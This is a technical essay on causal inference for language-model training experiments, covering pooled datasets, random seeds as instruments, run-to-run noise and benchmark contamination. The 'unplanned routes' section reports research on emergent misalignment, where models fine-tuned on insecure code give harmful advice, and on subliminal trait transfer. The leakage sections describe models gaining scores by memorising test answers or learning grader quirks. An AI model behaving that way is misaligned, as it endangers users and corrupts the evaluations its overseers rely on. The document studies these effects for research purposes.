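| Debugging logs | 30 | +6 | +5 | +9 |
| Self-checking proofs | 40 | +8 | +9 | +12 |
| **Estimated effect of checking** | | **20** | **20** | **30** |

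In the fourth column, the direct effects are +1, −1, −1 and +1 points. The Wald ratios for the individual datasets range from 15 to 30 points, but the slope is still correct because the direct effects are unrelated to the changes in uptake.

In the last column, each dataset's direct effect is 0.1 points for every percentage point of uptake. This could happen if the datasets with the best mathematics teach models both to check their steps and to do mathematics. The estimate is then 30 points instead of 20. The laboratory couldn't detect the error from the results, because the points lie exactly on a line and all four Wald ratios are 30.

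If dataset k changes uptake by πₖ and has a direct effect γₖ, then

slope = β + Cov(πₖ, γₖ) / Var(πₖ).

Pooling therefore doesn't require every direct effect to be zero, but it does require direct effects to be uncorrelated with changes in uptake. With only a few datasets, they may be correlated by chance. Some estimators tolerate invalid instruments under other assumptions, but agreement among several datasets is not enough by itself.

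A laboratory can also measure the other routes. Peysakhovich and Eckles call an experiment that changes several variables at once a "fat hand" intervention. For example, showing people more funny videos also changes how many serious ones they watch. As with the two pairs of names, the analyst can separate the variables' effects if there are at least as many experiments as variables and the experiments change the variables in different proportions. In the invented example, the laboratory could measure mathematical knowledge separately and include it in the analysis alongside checking. Someone could do a similar analysis of Tang and colleagues' 512 runs by measuring each model's skills. But only four of the five shares can vary freely, so a linear analysis that used the shares as instruments could separate the effects of at most four skills.

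Pooling has another bias, which remains even if exclusion holds. As with a single weak instrument, chance imbalances between groups pull the estimate towards the confounded regression. Peysakhovich and Eckles show that the bias does not disappear as the number of experiments grows, if each experiment stays the same size. For a single kind of uptake, their result is equivalent to

bias = (bias of the confounded regression) × (V/n) / (V/n + S),

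where V is the variance of uptake within a group, n is the number of units in each group, and S is the variance of true average uptake between groups. Suppose about 30% of models check their steps, so V is 0.21, and the true group averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so S is 0.01. With 20 models in each group, the pooled estimate keeps about 51% of the confounded regression's bias, however many datasets the laboratory tests. With 1,000 in each group it keeps about 2%, but few laboratories can afford 1,000 training runs per dataset.

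Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce this bias by treating a group's change in uptake as zero when it could easily be due to chance. They choose how strict to be by splitting each group in half and using uptake in one half to predict scores in the other, since chance imbalances don't carry over between halves. They tested the method on simulated scores with known effects, using the changes in uptake from 798 real Facebook test groups. It did almost as well as an estimator that was given the true changes in uptake.

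Filtering helped in the Facebook tests because a few had far larger effects than the rest, so the groups that passed the filter mostly had real effects. Angrist and Kolesár found that discarding weak results usually makes the bias worse, but they studied a single instrument, where a strong result can easily be due to chance. Filtering will help much less if a laboratory's datasets all change a skill by similar small amounts, and it does nothing about direct effects.

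### Randomising runs or items

Because training runs are expensive, a laboratory might randomise items within a single run instead of randomising across several runs. For example, it could include a random half of 1,000 theorems in the training data and then ask the model about all of them. This gives 1,000 units from one run.

Suppose the model correctly answers 70% of questions about the included theorems and 60% of questions about the others, while a model trained without any of the theorems correctly answers 45%. Comparing the two sets of questions gives an effect of 10 points. But the model averages 65% over all the questions, 20 points more than the one trained without the theorems. Training on 500 theorems made it better at mathematics in general, which raised its score on both sets.

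If G is the general gain, s is the extra gain on an included item and a is the score without any of them, then

Yᵢ = a + G + sZᵢ.

The difference between the included and excluded items is s, because G is common to both and cancels. The no-interference assumption fails, because the score on an excluded theorem depends on which others were included. Comparing items is still useful for measuring memorisation, such as of test items that leaked into the training data, but it can't serve as an instrument for a skill that belongs to the whole model. A model that has learned to check its steps can do so on both included and excluded items, so uptake may not differ between them, in which case the first stage is zero.

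Randomising whole runs keeps the general gain in the comparison, but the sample size is then the number of runs, not the number of test questions. Putting several experiments in one run saves money but can make them less independent.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that results for individual items can differ greatly from results for whole categories of data. They trained small models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then tested them on problems that require adding and then multiplying, a sequence missing from the training data. Over short stretches of training, they could accurately predict how removing particular blocks of 512 tokens would affect the model. But a block's ranking in one run was almost useless for predicting its ranking in another run with a different seed or different settings (rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09).

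The average effect of a single block of worked examples was near zero, because some blocks helped and others harmed. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples, a model with 152 million parameters solved none of 200 test problems. It solved an average of 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks instead. Presumably the model can do without any one worked example as long as it can learn the same thing from thousands of others.

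Even this result doesn't show that the worked examples taught the model to combine operations. They had the same format as the test, so without them the model may have been unable to write its answers in the required form. After web text was deleted, the model solved about 15 more problems than after random deletion, but the deletion had also raised the share of arithmetic in its training data from 50.0% to 57.1%. Lee and colleagues therefore don't treat the gain as the effect of removing web text.

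### Unplanned routes from data to behaviour

Researchers who use a dataset to teach a model a particular skill usually read some of the data to judge what else it might teach. Work on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning shows that these judgements can be very unreliable.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o and other models on coding answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advising users to electrocute themselves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) both describe two controls from the original study. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational.

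Suppose someone used the insecure code as an instrument, treating the habit of writing such code as uptake and harmful advice as the score. The Wald ratio would attribute all the harmful advice to the coding habit. But the models in the educational arm presumably learned to write insecure code too, and they didn't give harmful advice. The data must therefore affect behaviour in another way, perhaps through what it implies about the kind of assistant that would hide flaws in its code.

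*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests one such route. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model's activations that seemed to represent a misaligned persona. When they removed these directions throughout training on data that normally causes misalignment, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to an unmodified model made it misaligned.

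If the persona is the uptake, this is close to a direct test of exclusion. The researchers assigned the harmful data, blocked uptake and found no remaining effect on the score. The test is valid only if they blocked nothing but the persona. The directions they removed overlapped with one associated with ordinary assistant behaviour, so they repeated the experiment without the overlap and again found no misaligned answers. Removing the directions could still have stopped the model from learning something else that matters. Even so, an arm that blocks uptake gives much better evidence for exclusion than a plausible argument about the data, and other training experiments could include one.

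Domingues and colleagues trained each of eight models once on each of 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers. Misalignment barely changed in these controls, so the harmful answers caused the misalignment, rather than the prompts. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had changed, such as deception, discrimination or dangerous advice. An experimenter who measured only the overall rate would treat these models as having the same uptake, although the different changes in behaviour could have quite different effects on another score.

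Superficial features of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. When the lengths were equalised and the meaning kept the same, the models could again be pushed back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The choice of test questions also affects the result. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was uneven across questions, and that a model's activations before the harmful training could predict where it would appear.

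In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that shows a reader no sign of it. For example, researchers prompt a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies when it occurs.

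Whether the student picks up the teacher's preference depends heavily on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when the addition was neither very small nor very large, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In one version, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

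Subliminal learning probably isn't a problem in every experiment, but neither reading the data nor testing with a different system prompt can rule it out. The risk is greatest when a model writes the data for one arm and people, or another model, write it for the other. A laboratory testing the effect of self-checks in proofs should have the same model write proofs with and without the checks. The model's other traits will then be more similar in the two arms, although telling it to check each step may change some of them.

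Nief and colleagues also found that the seed for generating the numbers mattered much more than the seed for training the student. Training twenty students on one set of numbers would therefore give a precise estimate for that set, but little information about other sets the same teacher could generate. An experimenter who wants to generalise has to generate several datasets for each arm and count each dataset, rather than each student, as one observation.

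## Can random seeds serve as an instrument?

A laboratory that can't afford to build several datasets can retrain on the same data with different seeds. If some of the resulting models acquire a skill and others don't, comparing them might show how much the skill adds to the score.

### What a seed controls

During training, a seed usually determines the model's initial weights, the order of the data and which parts of the network are randomly switched off at each step (dropout). When the trained model answers questions, another seed may determine which words it samples.

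The code determines what a seed randomises. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models with seeds that set both the initial weights and the data order. Its code shuffled documents before cutting the text into sequences, so each seed also produced different sequences. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and dropout, but the code never passed it to the data shuffler, so every run read the data in the same order.

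Seeds satisfy independence if the laboratory chooses them before seeing any results and keeps every run. The seeds themselves don't have to be random, because a random number generator turns even a popular choice like 42 into initial weights that are unrelated to how well a recipe would otherwise perform.

For the same reason, a seed number has no fixed meaning. The same seed gives unrelated initial weights to models of different sizes (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*). Zhou, Savova and Wang trained a model on 13 language tasks with five seeds and found that no seed was best overall (2025, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*). If a laboratory compares seed A with seed B across many different recipes, the first stage will therefore probably be close to zero. The laboratory has to assign something that all the runs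 in an arm share, such as a particular order of the same data.

### A seed changes everything in the run

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), two models with the same architecture but different seeds learned the same retrieval task in different ways. One relied on four attention heads in its first layer, while the other also used heads in later layers. On unfamiliar inputs, the first model scored 0.33 and the second scored 0.66. If the broader circuit is the uptake, the Wald ratio is 33 points. But the seed changed the whole network, and the ratio would be the same for anything else that only the second model had.

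More seeds don't solve this. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 models, each with its own seed, and uses the seeds as 100 instruments. As with the pooled data experiments, small groups bias the estimate towards that of the confounded regression. Here each group contains only one model, so the two estimates are identical.

A correlation across seeds can have the opposite sign to the causal effect. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses, with 15 combinations of seeds for each of 18 settings. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One requires only that a string have as many opening as closing parentheses, while the other also requires them to nest properly. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. But when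 Li and colleagues replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, models with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely, which means those heads had been suppressing it.

As with induction heads, a test on the finished model can't rule out an effect during training, but the correlation could equally be a side effect of learning the rule.

### How much do models differ between seeds?

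Van der Wal and colleagues did 45 new training runs, nine for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, where the training loss spiked and accuracy fell. Individual answers varied much more. At the end of training, agreement between models with different seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

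Internal skills also seem to develop on a similar schedule across seeds. The models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, roughly when other researchers have found induction heads forming. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that early changes may be too consistent across seeds to reveal much about how circuits form. If uptake were defined as having an induction head by step 10,000, for example, the seed would have almost no first-stage effect on it.

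*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word-by-word predictions of models trained with five seeds from the same collection. The models became more alike while they were learning how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they learned to use context. After about step 2,000 they slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended training about as different as they began. Predictions of rare words, and of nouns, verbs and adjectives, still depended most on the seed. Seeds may therefore be stronger instruments for knowledge of rare words than for general skills, but perhaps only in small models.

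Changing the seed can shift benchmark scores considerably even in somewhat larger models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on a test of extracting information from documents. Large differences remained when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights.

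Some of this variation may be luck on particular questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, such luck could easily separate the best and worst of eight equally able models by 4 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured how much of the variation among image classifiers was luck. Jordan trained 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the network that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

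The networks' errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independent errors would mean that 21.97% got both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. If a share εᵢ of networks get image i wrong, independent errors on n images produce a variance in accuracy of (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Any excess reflects real differences between networks, so for a large test set

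variance in true accuracy ≈ variance in test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

True accuracy here means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. The next table gives Jordan's estimates of the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs, including runs that fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT. The last column gives the share of the variance in test accuracy that reflects differences in true accuracy between runs.

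| Training | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Standard deviation of true accuracy | Real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Seeds produce real differences when training is short or unstable, as it was for BERT-large. Seeds also matter more on unfamiliar inputs. For networks trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds was 0.034 points on photographs like those in the training set but 0.257 on sketches. But in a stable, fully trained model, the seed may affect ability so little that the first stage is very weak.

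### When one test measures both uptake and score

Luck on a test can also create an apparent effect. Suppose a laboratory measures arithmetic skill by accuracy on a set of sums, and its mathematics test includes the same sums. A model that gets a few extra sums right by luck will score higher on both, even if arithmetic skill has no effect on the rest of the test.

Let u be the luck in measured uptake and v the luck in the measured score, both unrelated to the true values D and Y. Across seeds, the slope of measured score on measured uptake is

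slope = [Cov(D, Y) + Cov(u, v)] / [Var(D) + Var(u)].

If both measures share the same luck, Cov(u, v) equals Var(u). With the spreads from the 64-pass CIFAR-10 runs, luck makes up 95% of the variance in measured uptake. The slope would then be 0.95 even if true uptake and the true score were unrelated.

Measuring uptake and score on separate test items removes Cov(u, v), as long as errors on different items are independent. But Var(u) is still in the denominator, so in this example the slope would be only 5% of its value without luck. The laboratory can correct this by measuring uptake on two separate sets of items, A and B, and the score on a third, C:

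Cov(uptake on A, score on C) / Cov(uptake on A, uptake on B) = Cov(D, Y) / Var(D).

One measurement of uptake can serve as an instrument for the other. This removes the effect of luck but not the confounding, because the seed can still affect the score in ways other than through uptake. It also needs many runs. If only 5% of the variance in measured uptake is real, the correlation between the two measurements is about 0.05, and the laboratory would need about 1,600 runs for that correlation to be statistically significant.

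### When the seed works like a switch

Seeds are more promising when they determine whether a model acquires a skill at all. Zhao and colleagues took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained it with 80 different seeds. A tenth of the training data were multiple-choice questions. The retrained models formed two groups on a multiple-choice test. One group scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing.

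The models split into two groups only near a threshold. Most failed to learn the format with 5% multiple-choice data, and all learned it with more than 20%. A larger model learned it with 10%. An estimate based on whether a model learned the format would apply only to models that could easily have either learned it or failed to. The distribution of overall training loss across models had a single smooth peak, so the two groups probably don't just reflect good and bad training runs. But a single peak is also consistent with a small average difference in loss between the groups.

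To use the switch as an instrument, the laboratory must find something it can assign that makes the skill more likely. Data order is one candidate. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image models learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Every run started from the same weights, so only the order of the data varied. Two of five runs of one model, and one of five runs of another, still did much worse than the rest on all three tests with unfamiliar images.

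Each data order was used only once, so we can't tell from those results whether an order that worked would work again from different initial weights. A laboratory could test this by training 50 sets of initial weights under two data orders, A and B. Suppose a circuit forms in 80% of the runs under A and 40% under B, and the average score is 6 points higher under A. The first stage is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the Wald ratio is 6 / 0.4 = 15 points.

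If training is fully deterministic, the laboratory can also see how each set of weights behaves under both orders. It can count the defiers, where the circuit forms only under B, instead of assuming there are none. It can also compare scores under A and B for the sets of weights where the circuit forms under both orders or neither. If these scores are consistently higher under A, data order must affect the score in some way other than by changing whether the circuit forms. For example, order A might leave the most useful data until last, avoid a loss spike or help a second circuit to form. A direct effect could still be confined to the compliers, so finding no difference in the other groups wouldn't prove exclusion.

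The larger worry is that neither order may consistently favour the circuit. Jordan confirmed Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in a network's initial weights can produce as much variation as changing the seed, although this depends on how long the network is trained. If training is that sensitive, the circuit may form about equally often under any order, and the first stage will be close to zero.

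Few experiments separate the sources of randomness well. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared models that differed only in initial weights or only in data order, and found tentative signs that data order had more effect than initial weights on which data influenced the model. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varied the random choice of training documents separately from the training seed. In a 3.3-billion-parameter model, scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across choices of documents and 0.09 across training seeds. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the choice of documents produced the smaller standard deviation, 0.26 points compared with 0.41 across training seeds. Each figure came from three seeds, so this reversal could easily be chance.

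### Choosing the best seed

Independence fails if a laboratory tries several seeds and keeps the best. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average. For BERT-base, that would add about 1.2 points to test accuracy but only about 0.1 points to true accuracy. If the laboratory tried ten seeds with a new dataset and only one without it, the dataset would appear to help by about 1.2 points even if it had no effect. For BERT-large, most of the gain would be real, but the comparison would still be unfair.

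A seed that scores well on one test by luck often doesn't score well on another. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for three seeds of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the AIME mathematics competition. The seed with the lowest accuracy on the 2024 problems (46.2%) had the highest accuracy on the 2026 problems (45.0%).

Discarding failed runs causes a similar bias. If a dataset makes loss spikes more common, removing the runs that spiked hides part of the dataset's effect. A laboratory should decide in advance how many seeds each arm gets and which technical faults justify a rerun. Both arms can use the same seeds, but the runs may then be less independent than the analysis assumes.

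### Measuring run-to-run noise

Seeds are much more useful for measuring how much scores vary when nothing of interest has changed. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two versions of cleaned web text. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the higher-scoring text beat the best run on the other. The standard error of the difference is about 0.002, so the choice of text almost certainly affected the scores. With one run on each version, the standard error would have been about 0.005, and the researchers could not have estimated it from their own results.

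Run-to-run noise can be larger than the margin of error that researchers usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a benchmark of 1,000 questions, for which the usual margin of error is ±3.4 points, but variation between training runs was about twice as large. Independent errors on individual questions can't produce a spread that wide, so the runs probably differed in real ability.

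Repeated runs on a fixed test don't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tested one vision-language model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on every task measured. The model always chose its most likely next word, so the seed could have little effect. *VANTAGE-Bench* therefore compares models using intervals that account for the choice of test items. A laboratory comparing two training datasets needs several training runs on each to account for variation between runs, and enough questions to represent the skill it wants to measure.

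## How does evaluation leakage break exclusion?

More training runs and more test questions reduce the random variation in a score, but they don't remove the gain from having seen the test, because every run trained on the same data gets that gain. If an assigned dataset contains test questions, the laboratory has randomised the leak along with the rest of the data.

### Capability and test-specific gains

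We can split a model's score into three parts:

Y = C + L + e.

C is capability, meaning the score the model would average on fresh questions of the same kind with perfect marking. L is what it gains or loses on this particular test because of information about the test, and e is luck. Luck averages out between randomised arms, so

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = (E[C | Z = 1] − E[C | Z = 0]) + (E[L | Z = 1] − E[L | Z = 0]).

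If the data changes capability only through uptake, the difference in C is βπ. The difference in L is a direct effect, γ, which biases the Wald ratio by γ/π, as any other direct effect of that size would.

Suppose a laboratory adds arithmetic exercises to the training data of some randomly chosen models. It wants to know how much a model gains by learning to write out the digits it carries. The exercises include 25 of the 500 test questions, with their answers.

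| Test questions | Share of test | Accuracy without the exercises | Accuracy with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the exercises | 95% | 50% | 53% | 3 points |
| In the exercises | 5% | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| All | 100% | 50% | 55% | 5 |

Without the leak, accuracy on the 25 questions would presumably have risen to 53% as well. Seeing the answers therefore adds 40 points on 5% of the test, which is 2 of the 5 points gained overall. If half the models given the exercises learn to write out the digits, and no other models do, the Wald ratio is 5 / 0.5 = 10 points, but the skill actually raises accuracy by only 3 / 0.5 = 6 points.

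Dropping the leaked questions would fix this, but only because the laboratory knows which they are and they are as hard as the rest.

A leak that reaches both arms equally adds no direct effect, but it can hide part of a real gain. If every model has memorised 30% of the test, a 3-point improvement on the other questions raises the whole score by only 2.1 points. In experiments on scaffolds and prompts, leaks usually reach both arms equally because both use the same model. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that, for some tasks in this popular programming benchmark, every frontier model tested could reproduce either the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem. Two scaffolds compared on such tasks may look more alike than they are, unless one of them prompts the model to recall the fix.

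### What can leak?

A leak need not be a copy of the test. The next table uses one invented question, 47 × 86.

| What reaches the model | Example | What would expose the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "47 × 86" in a list of sums to practise | New sums of the same difficulty |
| The answer | "47 × 86 = 4,042" | New sums |
| A paraphrase | A story about 47 boxes of 86 pencils, with the total | The same story with new numbers |
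| The format | Thousands of questions with four options | The same sums with no options |
| Knowledge of the grader | Examples showing that the grader rejects "4,042" and accepts "4042" | A second grader, or marking by hand |

Format is the hardest case to classify. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models that had not learned to answer multiple-choice questions scored close to zero, whatever else they knew. Practice in a format counts as capability if the laboratory's claim is about work that uses the format. Learning to write valid JSON makes a model more useful if it must send JSON to other software, but learning to pick the longest of four options does not make it better at arithmetic. If the format is irrelevant to the claim, the laboratory can give both arms the same practice in it, which removes most of the difference.

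Graders can be a large source of test-specific gains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that a widely used program for marking mathematics scored the benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70%. A model could have gained many points by learning which answer formats the program accepted. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass such a test where an equally good programmer who hadn't seen it would fail.

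### The effect of a leaked answer

Ordinary benchmarks make L difficult to measure because a right answer may come from ability or from memory. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses programming tasks on which ability cannot help. A task might ask for all records whose value exceeds a threshold, and offer 3, 5, 7 and 9 as possible thresholds. Nothing in the task reveals the correct one, but a private list links it to the task's code name. The model picks a value, and software puts it into a ready-made program. Singh had already run all four versions of each program on hidden data and kept only tasks where one version passed every check and the others each failed at least a quarter.

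Singh made 1,024 of these tasks in SQL, a database language, and 1,024 in Python. For each language, one copy of each model trained on the answers to a random half of the tasks, and another copy trained on the other half. Each answer appeared 64 times, in two formats, among much unrelated material. Every task therefore has a score from a copy that saw its answer and one from a copy that didn't. The last three columns below give the difference between the two scores, in percentage points, for the original task, a reworded version, and a version with its tables or data fields renamed.

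| Model | Language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Original | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve 95% intervals exclude zero. Without the answer, the models score the 25% expected from guessing, so capability contributes nothing and the whole difference is L. The 25% score also means that learning half the answers did not help with the other half, unlike in the example of the 1,000 theorems.

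The effects are small for answers that appeared 64 times. A model would gain 3.22 points by knowing about 4% of the answers and guessing the rest, and 10.66 points by knowing about 14%. The effects are probably small partly because Singh applied the trained additions to the models' weights at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, and sampled answers with some randomness. Singh fixed these settings without using the results of the main experiment, but other settings would have given different effects. The intervals leave out variation between training runs, because Singh trained only one copy for each half of the tasks. The experiment is strong evidence that leaked answers can raise a score, but it gives only a weak indication of how many points a leak adds to any real benchmark.

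### Leaked solutions

When a model must write out a full solution, a leak helps only if the model can recall a long text accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, which prevents the contamination experiments from affecting one another but takes more compute than running several inside one training run.

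With up to about 10 copies of the test set in the training text, accuracy stayed near that of models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, it jumped towards 100%. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's.

The gain vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the problems. Whether they changed only the wording or only the numbers, no model they report solved more than 0.04% of the rewritten problems, even after 316 copies. The gain on the original problems was therefore all L. But these models are so small that they could hardly have learned competition mathematics from any data. A larger model might both memorise the leaked solutions and learn a method from them, and any gain from the method would be counted as capability on a rewritten test.

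Rewording removed the effect in the small models, which seem to have learned a sequence of words that began with the exact question. It didn't remove the effect in Singh's experiment, because the reworded tasks kept the code name that the model had learned to link with an answer. A laboratory that still sees a gain after rewording its test can't rule out leakage unless it also changes the fact that might have leaked.

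Randomness in sampling also separated memory from ability. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models with little contamination and cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. One wrong token can stop a model from reciting the rest of a solution, so accuracy falls most on long solutions. If a model reproduces each token correctly 99% of the time, it completes a 100-token solution in 37% of attempts and a 400-token solution in 2%. In the largest model, after training on 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by almost 100% on 400-token solutions. The estimated γ from a leak therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as on the data.

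The effect of a leak also depends on the measure. A single copy of the test set did not improve accuracy, but it clearly reduced the models' prediction error on the reference solutions. In most models the error fell below 3.594, which Schaeffer and colleagues estimate is the lowest a clean model could reach with any amount of computation. That limit is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve fitted to five small models. Still, a laboratory that uses prediction error as its score should worry about much smaller leaks than one that counts correct answers.

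### When clean data lowers a contaminated score

A dataset with no test questions can also have a direct effect if the model it trains has already seen the test. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their contaminated models further on the separate MATH training set. This reduced prediction error on the test in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it, made no difference at 10, and increased it above that. The contaminated models were still learning mathematics, as prediction error on problems with changed numbers fell in 14 of 17 conditions. But they were also forgetting the test, and above 10 copies this raised the error more than the gain in skill lowered it.

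If a laboratory had randomly assigned that training set to contaminated models, the effect of assignment would have had the wrong sign. L falls only in the assigned arm, so γ is negative even though the assigned data is clean. Extra web text can have the same effect by diluting what the model remembers. Checking the new dataset for test questions would not reveal this, so the laboratory would have to check the original training data or test on new problems.

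### Correcting a score by spiking the data

A laboratory that can't write a new test might try to subtract L from the score on the old one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose inserting some test items at random and at known rates. This shows how the model's predictions differ between items it has seen and items it hasn't.

The correction starts with a detector that gives each item a number, sᵢ. The best of those they tried looks at the tokens in an item that the model finds hardest to predict, since even unusual wording becomes predictable once the model has memorised it. The inserted and held-out items then convert this number into a probability that item i is contaminated:

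pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·sᵢ))).

The known items determine only a and b, which is why ten of them are enough. Next, the laboratory estimates qᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. Wei and colleagues based this on how confidently another model, Qwen3 8B, chose the right answer, and calibrated it on clean items. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all items of

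pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ.

An item that is almost certainly clean keeps its observed score, and one that is almost certainly contaminated gets its predicted score. If a correct answer has a contamination probability of p = 0.8 and a predicted score of q = 0.4, the item contributes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 instead of 1.

As a simpler correction, the laboratory can weight each item by 1 − pᵢ, so that contaminated items count for little, or it can ignore the observed results and average the qᵢ.

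Wei and colleagues tested all of these on a pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, except that one also saw items from five benchmarks. Each item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The score of the clean model, which saw none of these items, serves as the correct one. The table gives the typical error, in points, on simulated 500-question tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 30% of the questions contaminated. In the last two columns, the contaminated questions appeared at least 64 times in training and were either easy or hard for the clean model.

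| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions leaked | Hard questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weights of 1 − pᵢ | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Average of qᵢ | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

Heavy contamination of 30% of the questions caused an error of 13.1 points, so it raised accuracy on those questions by about 44 points. The combined method removes most of this error when the leaked questions are a random sample, but much less when they are the hard ones. When they are the easy ones, the method adds more than 10 points of error to a score that was nearly correct. A real leak isn't a random sample of a test, and the laboratory may not know whether the leaked questions are mostly hard or mostly easy.

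The detector barely works on items that appeared once, though these do little harm. Calibrating it on Wikipedia passages instead of test items often works nearly as well, so a laboratory would not have to spike every benchmark. But for MMLU questions with 16 copies, a similar detector calibrated this way had an error of 6.9 points, slightly worse than no correction. Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies. They took the results on uncontaminated questions from the clean model, so their error figures exclude ordinary differences between two training runs.

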